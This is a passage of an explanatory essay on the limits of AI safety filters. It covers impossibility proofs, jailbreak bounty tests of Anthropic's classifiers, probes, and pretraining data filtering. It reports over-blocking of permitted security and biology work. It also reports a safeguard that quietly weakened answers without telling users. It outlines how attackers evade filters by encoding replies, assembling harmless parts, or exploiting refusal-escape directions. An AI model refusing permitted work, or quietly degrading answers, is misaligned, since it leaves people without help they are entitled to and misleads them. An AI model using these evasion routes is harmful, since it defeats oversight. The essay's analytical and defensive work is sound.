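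The precedent is a fair warning, but in that case the flaw was already in the contracts. Here the developer would have to end up with a model that unlocks hidden requests and obeys them. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) quotes the natural objection to related cryptographic results, "SGD is not a cryptographer", referring to stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's weights. It responds with the hypothesis that ordinary safety training can produce similar concealment without an adversary. That may be true, but Ball and colleagues' proofs don't establish it.

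Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement, so safety has to be built into the model. Their own construction illustrates this quite well. The model in the proof does harm because it obeys whatever request it finds in the puzzle. A model with good judgement could solve the puzzle, read the request and refuse it without help from the filter.

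A developer might use a filter as capable as the model, but Ball and colleagues ask who would then make sure the filter was safe, and why anyone would keep the untrusted model when the filter could do its job. They raise the same questions about Yoshua Bengio's proposal to have a cautious "Scientist AI" supervise more dangerous systems. One reasonable answer is that a company might trust its filter more because it trained the filter for one narrow task. Another is that it might pay for a very capable filter only where the stakes are highest.

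The theorems also don't rule out a filter with access to the model's internal state. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues for examining that state, because external filters have no access to what happens between the prompt and the reply. The proofs therefore show only that a weak filter can't guarantee the safety of an arbitrary model. Experiments are needed to measure how often real filters fail.

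### Rules that no program can apply perfectly

The theory of computation provides a different kind of impossibility result. A rule is decidable if some program can check any text against it and always reach the right verdict in finite time. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because a program can search for them. No program can reliably enforce a ban on code that would ever delete a user's files, because the code might delete them only after finishing a calculation, and no general method can tell whether a calculation will finish.

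*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that can produce any finite text. It proves that a filter can block every forbidden text and allow all others if and only if the rule defining what is forbidden is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it. If the rule is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that run programs, and adds that no finite blacklist can catch every dangerous program.

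These results don't rule out a perfect filter for real chatbots. Their replies have a maximum length, so the number of possible replies is finite, and Amer and colleagues point out that a perfect filter then exists. It could be a lookup table, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of 1,000 tokens, the table would need 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries, so nobody will ever build it.

A system can also make infinitely many mistakes and still have a tiny error rate. For any pattern of use, some finite list of replies accounts for, say, 99.9999% of what the model will produce. Suppose a filter allowed the permitted replies on that list and blocked everything else. It would never let a forbidden reply through, and it would wrongly block fewer than one reply in a million. Amer and colleagues prove that such a filter exists for every rule, even an undecidable one, though no single procedure can construct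 it for every list.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) has a similar gap between counting and probability. It proves that a system with one adversarial prompt has infinitely many, because adding harmless text to a working prompt gives a longer prompt that also works. The number is finite if prompt length is limited, but in either case the count doesn't measure how hard the first one is to find.

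Averages are not much comfort against an adversary, however, and Amer and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose that a fraction a of all uses come from an attacker, that the attacker succeeds with probability s, and that each success does damage of at least L. Then

expected damage per use ≥ a × s × L

If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and does $1 million of damage with each success, the expected damage is at least $5 per use, even if the filter never makes a mistake with anyone else. They advise setting a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and adversary, instead of promising that failures will never happen.

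Perfect enforcement is sometimes possible for actions. If an agent can send payments only through a monitor that can block them, the monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on payments, however the agent's program works. This helps less with a chatbot, where the text itself may be harmful.

### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a user can collect permitted replies in separate conversations and combine them into something the developer would never have permitted. A filter that judges each reply separately cannot prevent this, however accurate it is. Similarly, an investor might work out a company's secret merger from flight records, hotel bookings and job adverts, none of which is secret.

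This result differs from the others because the harmful-output rate could be zero. Every reply would comply with the policy, and the user would still get what the policy was meant to prevent. This may be how the US government's investigators got much of their attack plan from ChatGPT.

The chatbot may have helped only a little in such a case. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a chatbot that supplies the letters of the alphabet has supplied every part of every dangerous document, but a person who can put the letters in the right order already knows what the document says. The parts are more dangerous when each takes expertise to produce and they are easy to assemble, and the chatbot may also explain how to assemble them.

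Glukhov and colleagues prove a second result, about encoded replies. If the model can encode its replies, and the user may know a code that the filter doesn't, then any harmless-looking reply could be a harmful one in code. A filter that must be certain therefore has to block every reply or none. Unlike their argument from undecidability, this proof holds for replies of limited length. But it assumes the user and the model can share any code, and it doesn't cover a filter that sees the request as well as the reply.

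*LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (2023) concludes that developers should treat harmful outputs as a security problem, using access controls and monitoring of users, and stop expecting a better classifier to solve it. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) develops a guarantee that limits how much forbidden information a user can infer from all the chatbot's answers together, by randomising some of them. The guarantee makes the chatbot less useful because harmless questions often draw on the same facts.

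### Do measured rates level off above zero?

Dutt and colleagues combined their theory with an experiment. They put filters around several models, sent them adversarial prompts, and increased the number of times the filter could query the model before it had to choose a reply. They report that the harmful-output rate fell at first and then levelled off, and they call the remaining rate a "harm floor". These are the results for their simplest filter, which collects several replies and returns the one with the lowest risk score:

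| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

The curves flatten, but the largest model's rate still fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries, so it's too early to conclude that the rate can't go below 9%.

The leftover rate is also surprisingly high. If every reply from the largest model had an independent 24% chance of being harmful, the chance that all 64 were harmful would be about 10⁻⁴⁰, and the filter would almost always have a safe reply to choose. So chance can't explain most of the remaining 9%. The model may have given harmful replies to certain prompts nearly every time, or the filter and the grader may have disagreed about which replies were harmful.

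The filter and the grader are quite likely to disagree, because both relied on keywords. The filter based its risk score on a list of words, and the grader looked for phrases of refusal and for signs of compliance, such as step-by-step instructions and terms for software exploits. A grader like this can fail a reply that explains an attack to warn against it, and pass a dangerous one that avoids the keywords. Another filter penalised very short replies, including some brief refusals. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human grading and that their floors are not definitive lower limits.

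A bigger problem is that Dutt and colleagues' filters always had to return one of the model's replies. A real filter can block all of them and send a fixed refusal. A filter that did so for every prompt would have a harmful-output rate of exactly zero and would never need to query the model. Their central proposition is that every filter with a limited number of queries leaves some minimum rate of harm. To rule out this case, it needs an extra condition, such as a minimum level of usefulness.

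One of the theorems behind the proposition doesn't give a fixed minimum either. For filters that see only statistical summaries, the remaining harm is at least some multiple of d/m, where d measures the complexity of the set of harmful replies and m is the number of queries. Since d/m shrinks towards zero as m grows, the theorem describes how many queries a low rate would require. A small additional test of five leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, also found some harmful replies from each, but its grading has the same weakness.

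### Can refusal depend on harm and nothing else?

In an ideal chatbot, only the harmfulness of a request would determine whether the model refused. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, ask whether the standard architecture allows this. Imagine a model with a refusal score of

R = 2h + 0.1s

where h is how harmful the model takes the request to be and s is some irrelevant feature, such as its tone. The model refuses when R is above 1. A request with h = 0.6 and s = 0 scores 1.2, and the model refuses it. If s falls to −3, the score drops to 0.9 and the model answers, although it considers the request exactly as harmful as before.

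Chen and colleagues call such a change a refusal-escape direction. They prove that several standard parts of a language model contribute to these directions almost everywhere, unless certain exact mathematical conditions hold. To remove the directions completely, the rest of the network would have to cancel those contributions while still allowing good answers to harmless requests. They conclude that there is a trade-off between safety and usefulness that depends on these conditions.

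The theorem assumes the input can vary smoothly, but users can only send whole tokens, and there may be no sentence that lies in the right direction. Size also matters, because if the 0.1 in the example were 0.00001, the model would still fall short of the ideal, but s would have to change enormously before anyone noticed.

Two other results are more hopeful. *RAPO* (2026) studies a simplified model in which a request mixes one harmful idea with k harmless ones, and proves that the number of reasoning steps devoted to safety must grow at least in proportion to k. A developer could plan for that growth. The proof doesn't show that longer reasoning works in a real chatbot, and in the experiments by Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, the written reasoning seldom changed whether a model refused.

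A method called SmoothLLM offers a guarantee against jailbreaks that stop working when a few characters change. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and goes with the majority of the model's responses. If each copy has an independent 80% chance of making the jailbreak fail, a majority of eleven copies will be safe about 99% of the time. The original proof assumed that enough changes would always break the jailbreak. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) makes the more plausible assumption that they usually will, and derives a probability of a successful defence. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who persuades the model over several turns in plain language, because a few wrong letters don't change what that person is asking for.

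### The results side by side

| Result | What it assumes | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive probability, formalised by Dutt and colleagues | Training never makes a possible reply impossible | Harmful replies keep a probability above zero | Whether that probability is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻³⁴ |
| Wolf and colleagues | A bad component that stays bad and stays distinguishable as the text grows | Some prompt brings it out, with a length that grows with log(1/α) | Whether real chatbots meet the assumptions |
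| Ball and colleagues, prompt filters | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the filter is much faster than the model | Some model defeats every such filter | Whether any real model resembles it |
| Amer and colleagues | The model can produce any finite text | A perfect filter exists only for a decidable rule | The average error rate, and replies of limited length |
| Glukhov and colleagues, harmless parts | The user knows what to ask for and how to combine it | Checking replies one by one can't prevent every harmful whole | How much the chatbot's help adds |
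| Harm-floor experiments by Dutt and colleagues | Keywords identify harm, and the filter must return one of the model's replies | Rates fell, then flattened between 9% and 26% with the simplest filter | Rates with human grading and filters that can refuse |
| Chen and colleagues | Inputs vary smoothly, and the network meets certain regularity conditions | Removing every refusal-escape direction competes with usefulness | Whether the remaining directions are large enough to exploit |
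| *Towards Realistic Guarantees* | Random changes to characters usually break the jailbreak | A probability that the defence succeeds | Jailbreaks that survive such changes |

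## What do classifiers around the model add, and what do they block by mistake?

The proofs about filters don't show how often a real filter fails, but developers have measured this for several of their own. When Anthropic tried thousands of jailbreak prompts on a Claude model in early 2025, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded with safety classifiers around it. Later classifiers cost far less to run, but they all block some harmless requests, and they can block a great many in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

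### From a written list to a classifier

Anthropic's classifiers start from a plain-English list of what to allow and what to block, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers*. For chemical weapons, the allowed entries include explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the blocked entries include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The classifier needs the allowed entries to learn that chemistry as a whole is not forbidden.

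A helpful-only model then writes many requests and replies in each category. Software translates and rewords them, and puts some into the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier doesn't depend on one phrasing. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless requests and train another language model to tell the two kinds apart. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the chatbot.

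The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's request before the chatbot answered. The other read the reply as the chatbot wrote it, and after each token it estimated p, the probability that the finished reply would be harmful. It cut the reply off as soon as

p > τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower τ stops more harmful replies and more harmless ones. The classifier has to decide early because users see the text as it appears, and the company can't take back a paragraph that someone has already read.

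A classifier that scores every token can stop a reply at the four hundredth token as easily as at the first, so it makes up for the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues found.

### The first system and its public test

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 who took an active part spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical as a product.

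Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed gaps. Attackers did find such gaps, and nine reports got answers to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues reply that making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs detailed help with nearly all of them. They sketch a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all N steps is then

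0.6^N

or about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. They present this as an illustration, and it assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other way to fill the gaps. It offers little comfort about a trained chemist who is missing only one step.

The researchers found that one report seemed to answer everything only because of a software error. The classifier had flagged the replies correctly, but the system kept sending up to 128 more tokens.

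The researchers then built an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. It was this version that cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to break a system of this kind by getting it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own account, reports that nobody got through all eight in the first five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total.

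Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to learn that. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in real use it could have updated them as it saw what people were trying. Both points are fair, but 3,700 hours still sounds like better protection than it was, because many people put in those hours within a single week.

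### Checking more for less

The 2025 system judged requests and replies separately, so it could miss a reply that was harmful only in the context of the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. Attackers found fewer serious flaws in it, but it took 50% more compute to run.

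The researchers reduced the computation needed by checking in two stages. A lightweight classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to one that uses more computation, which decides whether to block it. The first stage can be overly sensitive because a false alarm there adds only a little computing time, and users don't notice it.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language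 model. They also average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word can't stop a reply.

A high-risk flaw, in their tests, was a jailbreak that got harmful answers to more than five of eight questions:

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk flaws per million attempts | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
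| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is enormous. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last figure comes from a single flaw in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, that many attempts should have turned up 3.7 flaws on average, and the chance of finding one or none would have been

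e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

The final system may be better than the first, but luck could also explain the difference. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between tests.

The new system flags 0.05% of traffic, compared with the 0.38% reported for the old design in 2025. But when the researchers rebuilt the old design, it flagged only 0.073%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the new design, such as better training data or a different threshold.

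Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours of attempts. This offers limited reassurance, because participants in the public challenge needed about twice as many hours to find one. Experts outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Some jailbreaks make the model less useful to the attacker. Two that could get past the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. Developers can't rely on this effect, because the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks left models about as accurate as they had been without safeguards.

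Google also uses probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, work that led to probes now running in the public version of Gemini. Requests with very low probe scores go through, and the system can immediately block those with very high scores. A larger model judges only the uncertain cases, which make up less than 10% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than the larger model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

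Long inputs were the main difficulty, because averaging scores across a long document can hide one dangerous paragraph. Kramár and colleagues got better results from probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens. However, they concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their results suggest that probes can catch careless misuse with little computation, but offer little evidence that they can stop a determined user.

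According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also checks conversations in two stages, but its first stage looks for a topic rather than signs of a jailbreak. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation is related to biology, and if it is, a slower one checks it for harm.

### When two layers miss the same things

Developers call the use of several imperfect safeguards together defence in depth. The hope is that each will catch what the others miss. For two layers, the share of harmful requests that gets past both is

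share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose the first layer misses 5% of harmful requests and the second misses 10%. If the second still misses 10% of the requests that get past the first, the two together miss 0.5%. If it misses 40% of those requests, because they are hard for both layers to catch, the two together miss 2%. If it misses all of them, the total is 5%, the same as with no second layer.

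The more layers there are, the more it matters whether their failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincide.

A single event can disable several safety layers that seem separate. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb that fell from an aircraft that was breaking up. The bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up made two more useless, leaving only one.

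Anthropic's layers have much in common. The classifiers that guard Claude are mostly versions of Claude, trained on examples that other Claude models wrote. If all these models fail to recognise an idea as dangerous, it may get past every layer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different AI models make more correlated errors as they become more capable, so the problem could grow.

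Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers scored the same jailbreak attempts. Two separate language models gave more similar scores than the probe and a language model did, although all of them had learned from the same kind of data. Pairing the probe with one language model also stopped more jailbreaks than pairing the two language models, and used less compute. So a developer adding a layer may gain more from a different kind of classifier than from a second good one of the same kind.

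Even measured overlap describes only the requests in the test, and a determined user will keep looking for the ones that every layer misses.

### How long a jailbreak stays useful

A company that runs its own model can also limit how often people reuse a jailbreak. It can find and ban accounts that keep setting off the classifiers, and retrain the classifiers on whatever got through. These measures don't lower the success rate of the first attempt.

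Suppose that it takes F days to find a new jailbreak, and that the developer closes it W days later. Someone who starts again every time will have a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

W / (F + W)

The one serious flaw in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find, or about four working days. If each such flaw took that long to find and two weeks to fix, a persistent attacker would have a way in 78% of the time. If fixes took one day, that would fall to 20%.

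Banning accounts makes it harder to search for flaws. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on that system and found one flaw. If Anthropic had closed each account after a hundred attempts, the attackers would have needed nearly 2,000 accounts.

A developer can fix only the jailbreaks it finds out about, though, so an attacker who keeps one private and uses it sparingly may be able to keep using it for a long time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return after the government had it withdrawn. The company promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and invited outside researchers to send in what they found. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak behind the dispute in over 99% of cases, but this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

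Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. Some business customers want the company to keep none of their data, which leaves no past conversations to search. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic introduced in September to combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

### Fifty thousand wrong blocks

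Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier will block more harmless requests than harmful ones. For example, if one in 10,000 requests is harmful, ten million requests will include 1,000 harmful ones. A classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones would block 950 of those 1,000, but also about 50,000 harmless requests, so only about one in 54 blocked requests would be harmful.

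In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then

share of blocks that are correct = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

Catching every harmful request would hardly change the share of blocks that are correct, because c can rise only from 95% to 100%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the developer would have to reduce f from 0.5% to below 0.01%, or about one harmless request in 10,500.

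Anthropic's 2026 system gets much closer to this. It flags 0.05% of traffic, which would be 5,000 of the ten million requests. At most 1,000 of those could be harmful, so at least four in five blocks would still be wrong, but 4,000 wrong blocks are far more tolerable than 50,000. The prototype that refused 44% of traffic would have blocked 4.4 million requests.

An average error rate also doesn't show whose requests get blocked. Suppose 100,000 of the ten million requests, or one in a hundred, are about computer security. If all 50,000 wrong blocks fall on those requests, the classifier is still 99.5% accurate on harmless traffic overall, but it is wrong half the time for a security engineer. Sharma and colleagues saw a milder version of this when their classifiers wrongly refused chemistry questions noticeably more often than other questions.

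Anthropic estimated early on that Claude Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests that triggered the safeguards, Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. The safeguards made it miss about 40% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

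### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Many of these blocks were deliberate. In July 2026, Anthropic published the categories behind Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. "Prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than they help defenders. "High-risk dual use" covers the daily work of professionals who break into systems with permission, and Anthropic blocks that too until it can better verify who is asking. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Debugging and fixing known flaws count as "benign".

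Anthropic blocks a large fraction of requests in the low-risk category as a safety margin, though it doesn't consider them very worrying. For Fable 5, the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

The margin also weakens jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier rates how dangerous requests are from 0 to 100, and a jailbreak lowers any request's score by 30 points. A request for ransomware normally scores 90, and a request to scan one's own website for common flaws scores 40. If the classifier blocks everything above 70, the ransomware request gets through because the jailbreak lowers its score to 60. If the classifier blocks everything above 20, it still stops the ransomware request, and the jailbreak only gets the scan through, with a score of 10. A stronger jailbreak that lowered scores by 80 points would get the ransomware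 request past either threshold.

When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8. Users whose requests are blocked by mistake therefore still get an answer. If the weaker model helps with something it shouldn't, the damage is limited because it can provide less information that is dangerous. The answer may be worse, however. In one test of long professional tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had diverted responses to Opus 4.8. Those tasks may have been harder, which could explain some of the difference.

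Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. In August, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out more kinds of harmless use and retrained it. Biology requests then went to the weaker model, by now Opus 5, about 85% less often. People could ask Fable 5 about their lab results, but they still couldn't use it for professional research in fields such as virology or drug development.

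An 85% cut in over-blocking within two months suggests that much of it came from a crude first version of the classifier and was unnecessary for safety. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but it did not say how many more a narrower classifier might miss, so outsiders can't judge the trade-off.

### The complaints and the reply

Security professionals began to complain as soon as Fable 5 came out. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that the model rejected anything even "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian version of the report (2026) also includes security veteran Matt Suiche's complaint that when a user asks for secure code, Fable treats good programming practice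 as security work and switches the user to the weaker model. He thought the classifier was reacting to keywords, though he called the caution understandable.

In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for simple security problems in their own product. It found one and fixed it with a single line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic offers exemptions through its Cyber Verification Program, but the engineer objected to waiting several working days, handing over an identity document and giving up protections against data retention with no guarantee of approval. The engineer then finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model.

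KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) cautions that this is one person's experience and that the post doesn't name the Claude model involved. It also notes that Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows people to test systems they own, so the request the classifiers blocked was probably harmless by the company's own rules.

The engineer argues that the blocks hurt only honest people, because criminals will use models without safeguards. This is largely right for easy flaws. If GLM 5.3 can find and fix a flaw, it can also find that flaw for a criminal, so blocking Claude protects no one. The argument is much weaker for flaws that only the best models can find, which Anthropic says it most wants to keep from attackers. Blocking help with those flaws may be worthwhile for the months that open models take to catch up.

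Anthropic's head of product management told Fortune at launch that the company knew it would block some harmless requests at first and wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could. A day later, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats, and said it was working to reduce them "as fast as possible" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

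Anthropic apologised for a different safeguard, which had made Fable 5 give weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, and after an outcry it agreed to make the limits visible. Users can report a wrong block only if they know about it, so hiding a safeguard also removes one way for the developer to find its mistakes.

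Verification programmes may be the best solution. In the base-rate formula, h should be far lower among people whose identity and job the company has checked, so the company can raise the threshold for them and keep it strict for everyone else. But as the engineer's complaint shows, a busy person with a one-line fix may find it quicker to switch to another model than to get verified.

### Is this still an answer about training?

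A low rate of harmful output from a chatbot protected by classifiers is weak evidence about how well its safety training works. Sharma and colleagues measured the effects of safety training and classifiers separately, using a sample of prompts from their first group of attackers. About 16% of the attempts succeeded against a model with no safety training. Safety training reduced this to about 14%. Adding a classifier on requests reduced it to 2%, and adding a second classifier on replies reduced it to 0.5%.

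This comparison is biased against safety training because the attackers wrote their prompts to get past a safety-trained model. The 16% is low because they had often changed a question so much that even an unguarded model's answer no longer counted as harmful. Training does much better on plain requests, and Fable 5 handles nearly all of them safely without a classifier. But against the deliberate attacks in this test, nearly all of the reduction came from the classifiers.

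Classifiers are also trained to recognise harm, so a developer that uses them could fairly claim that training had made its product safer, but not that the chatbot had learned to refuse. The difference matters wherever the classifiers are looser or missing, as with Mythos 5 and open-weight models.

Classifiers also suit some harms better than others. A written list can separate high-school chemistry from the purification of a nerve agent. It is much harder to list what a chatbot must not write to someone in despair, because the harm may come from agreeing with them too many times.

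## Would a differently built chatbot do better?

Refusal training and classifiers leave dangerous knowledge in the model and are meant to keep it out of the chatbot's answers. People who call a harmful-output rate of zero unrealistic usually have in mind chatbots built this way, with one general model trained on nearly everything its developer could collect and available to anyone. But developers could change each of these features. Researchers have tried leaving dangerous text out of the training data, deleting knowledge after training, and banning only one topic, and companies have started to check who is asking.

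### Leaving the dangerous text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. They used another model to compile a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The strong filter removed every document flagged using this list, about 8% of the main training documents and 9% of those in the final stage. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and kept nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

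The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that are closely related to dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this set, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

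A jailbreak is much less useful against a model like this. If a recipe depends on twenty facts, and the model can only guess among four plausible options for each, it will get all twenty right about once in a trillion attempts. The probability of a correct recipe is still above zero, but it is too small to matter, and the user couldn't tell the correct recipe from the wrong ones. The model might not refuse, though, so it could still do badly on a test that counts refusals.

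Because anyone can retrain a downloadable model, O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the removed topic. The models resisted 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. That is a big improvement, but the attack took only 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think the text may be harder to get than the computing time. The documents and questions they used were fairly harmless, yet had cost over $200,000 to put together.

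In a simpler test, the researchers used 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models could answer well when the prompt included the abstract, because a model that can read scientific prose can use a fact it has never seen before. This is a serious weakness of filtering for a chatbot that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who can search for a paper doesn't need the chatbot to find it. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires finding and combining dozens of papers.

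A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of the forbidden topic. Adding it stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards held up when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien has written on the forum LessWrong that aggressive filtering may work for a while but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

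### Does filtering work on larger models?

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering lowered a model's score on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on their other tests. Since guessing scores 25%, they describe this as a 33% reduction:

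(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so the result gives little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that knows a lot. The researchers didn't test whether retraining or a helpful prompt would bring the knowledge back.

They also found that it is hard to tell in advance whether a filter will work. One of their classifiers was the best at recognising harmful documents in a test set written by a language model. But when they added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filtering. They suspect the real documents were too different from the artificial ones.

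The main follow-ups in 2026 used smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues had, but trained them in a range of sizes to see the trend. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With whole documents removed, it was as good as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the computation. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

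The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little of their knowledge of biology. They were also useless for harmless health questions. For example, one answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A filter for weapons knowledge would remove much less than all of medicine, but some of what it removed would be useful to vaccine developers.

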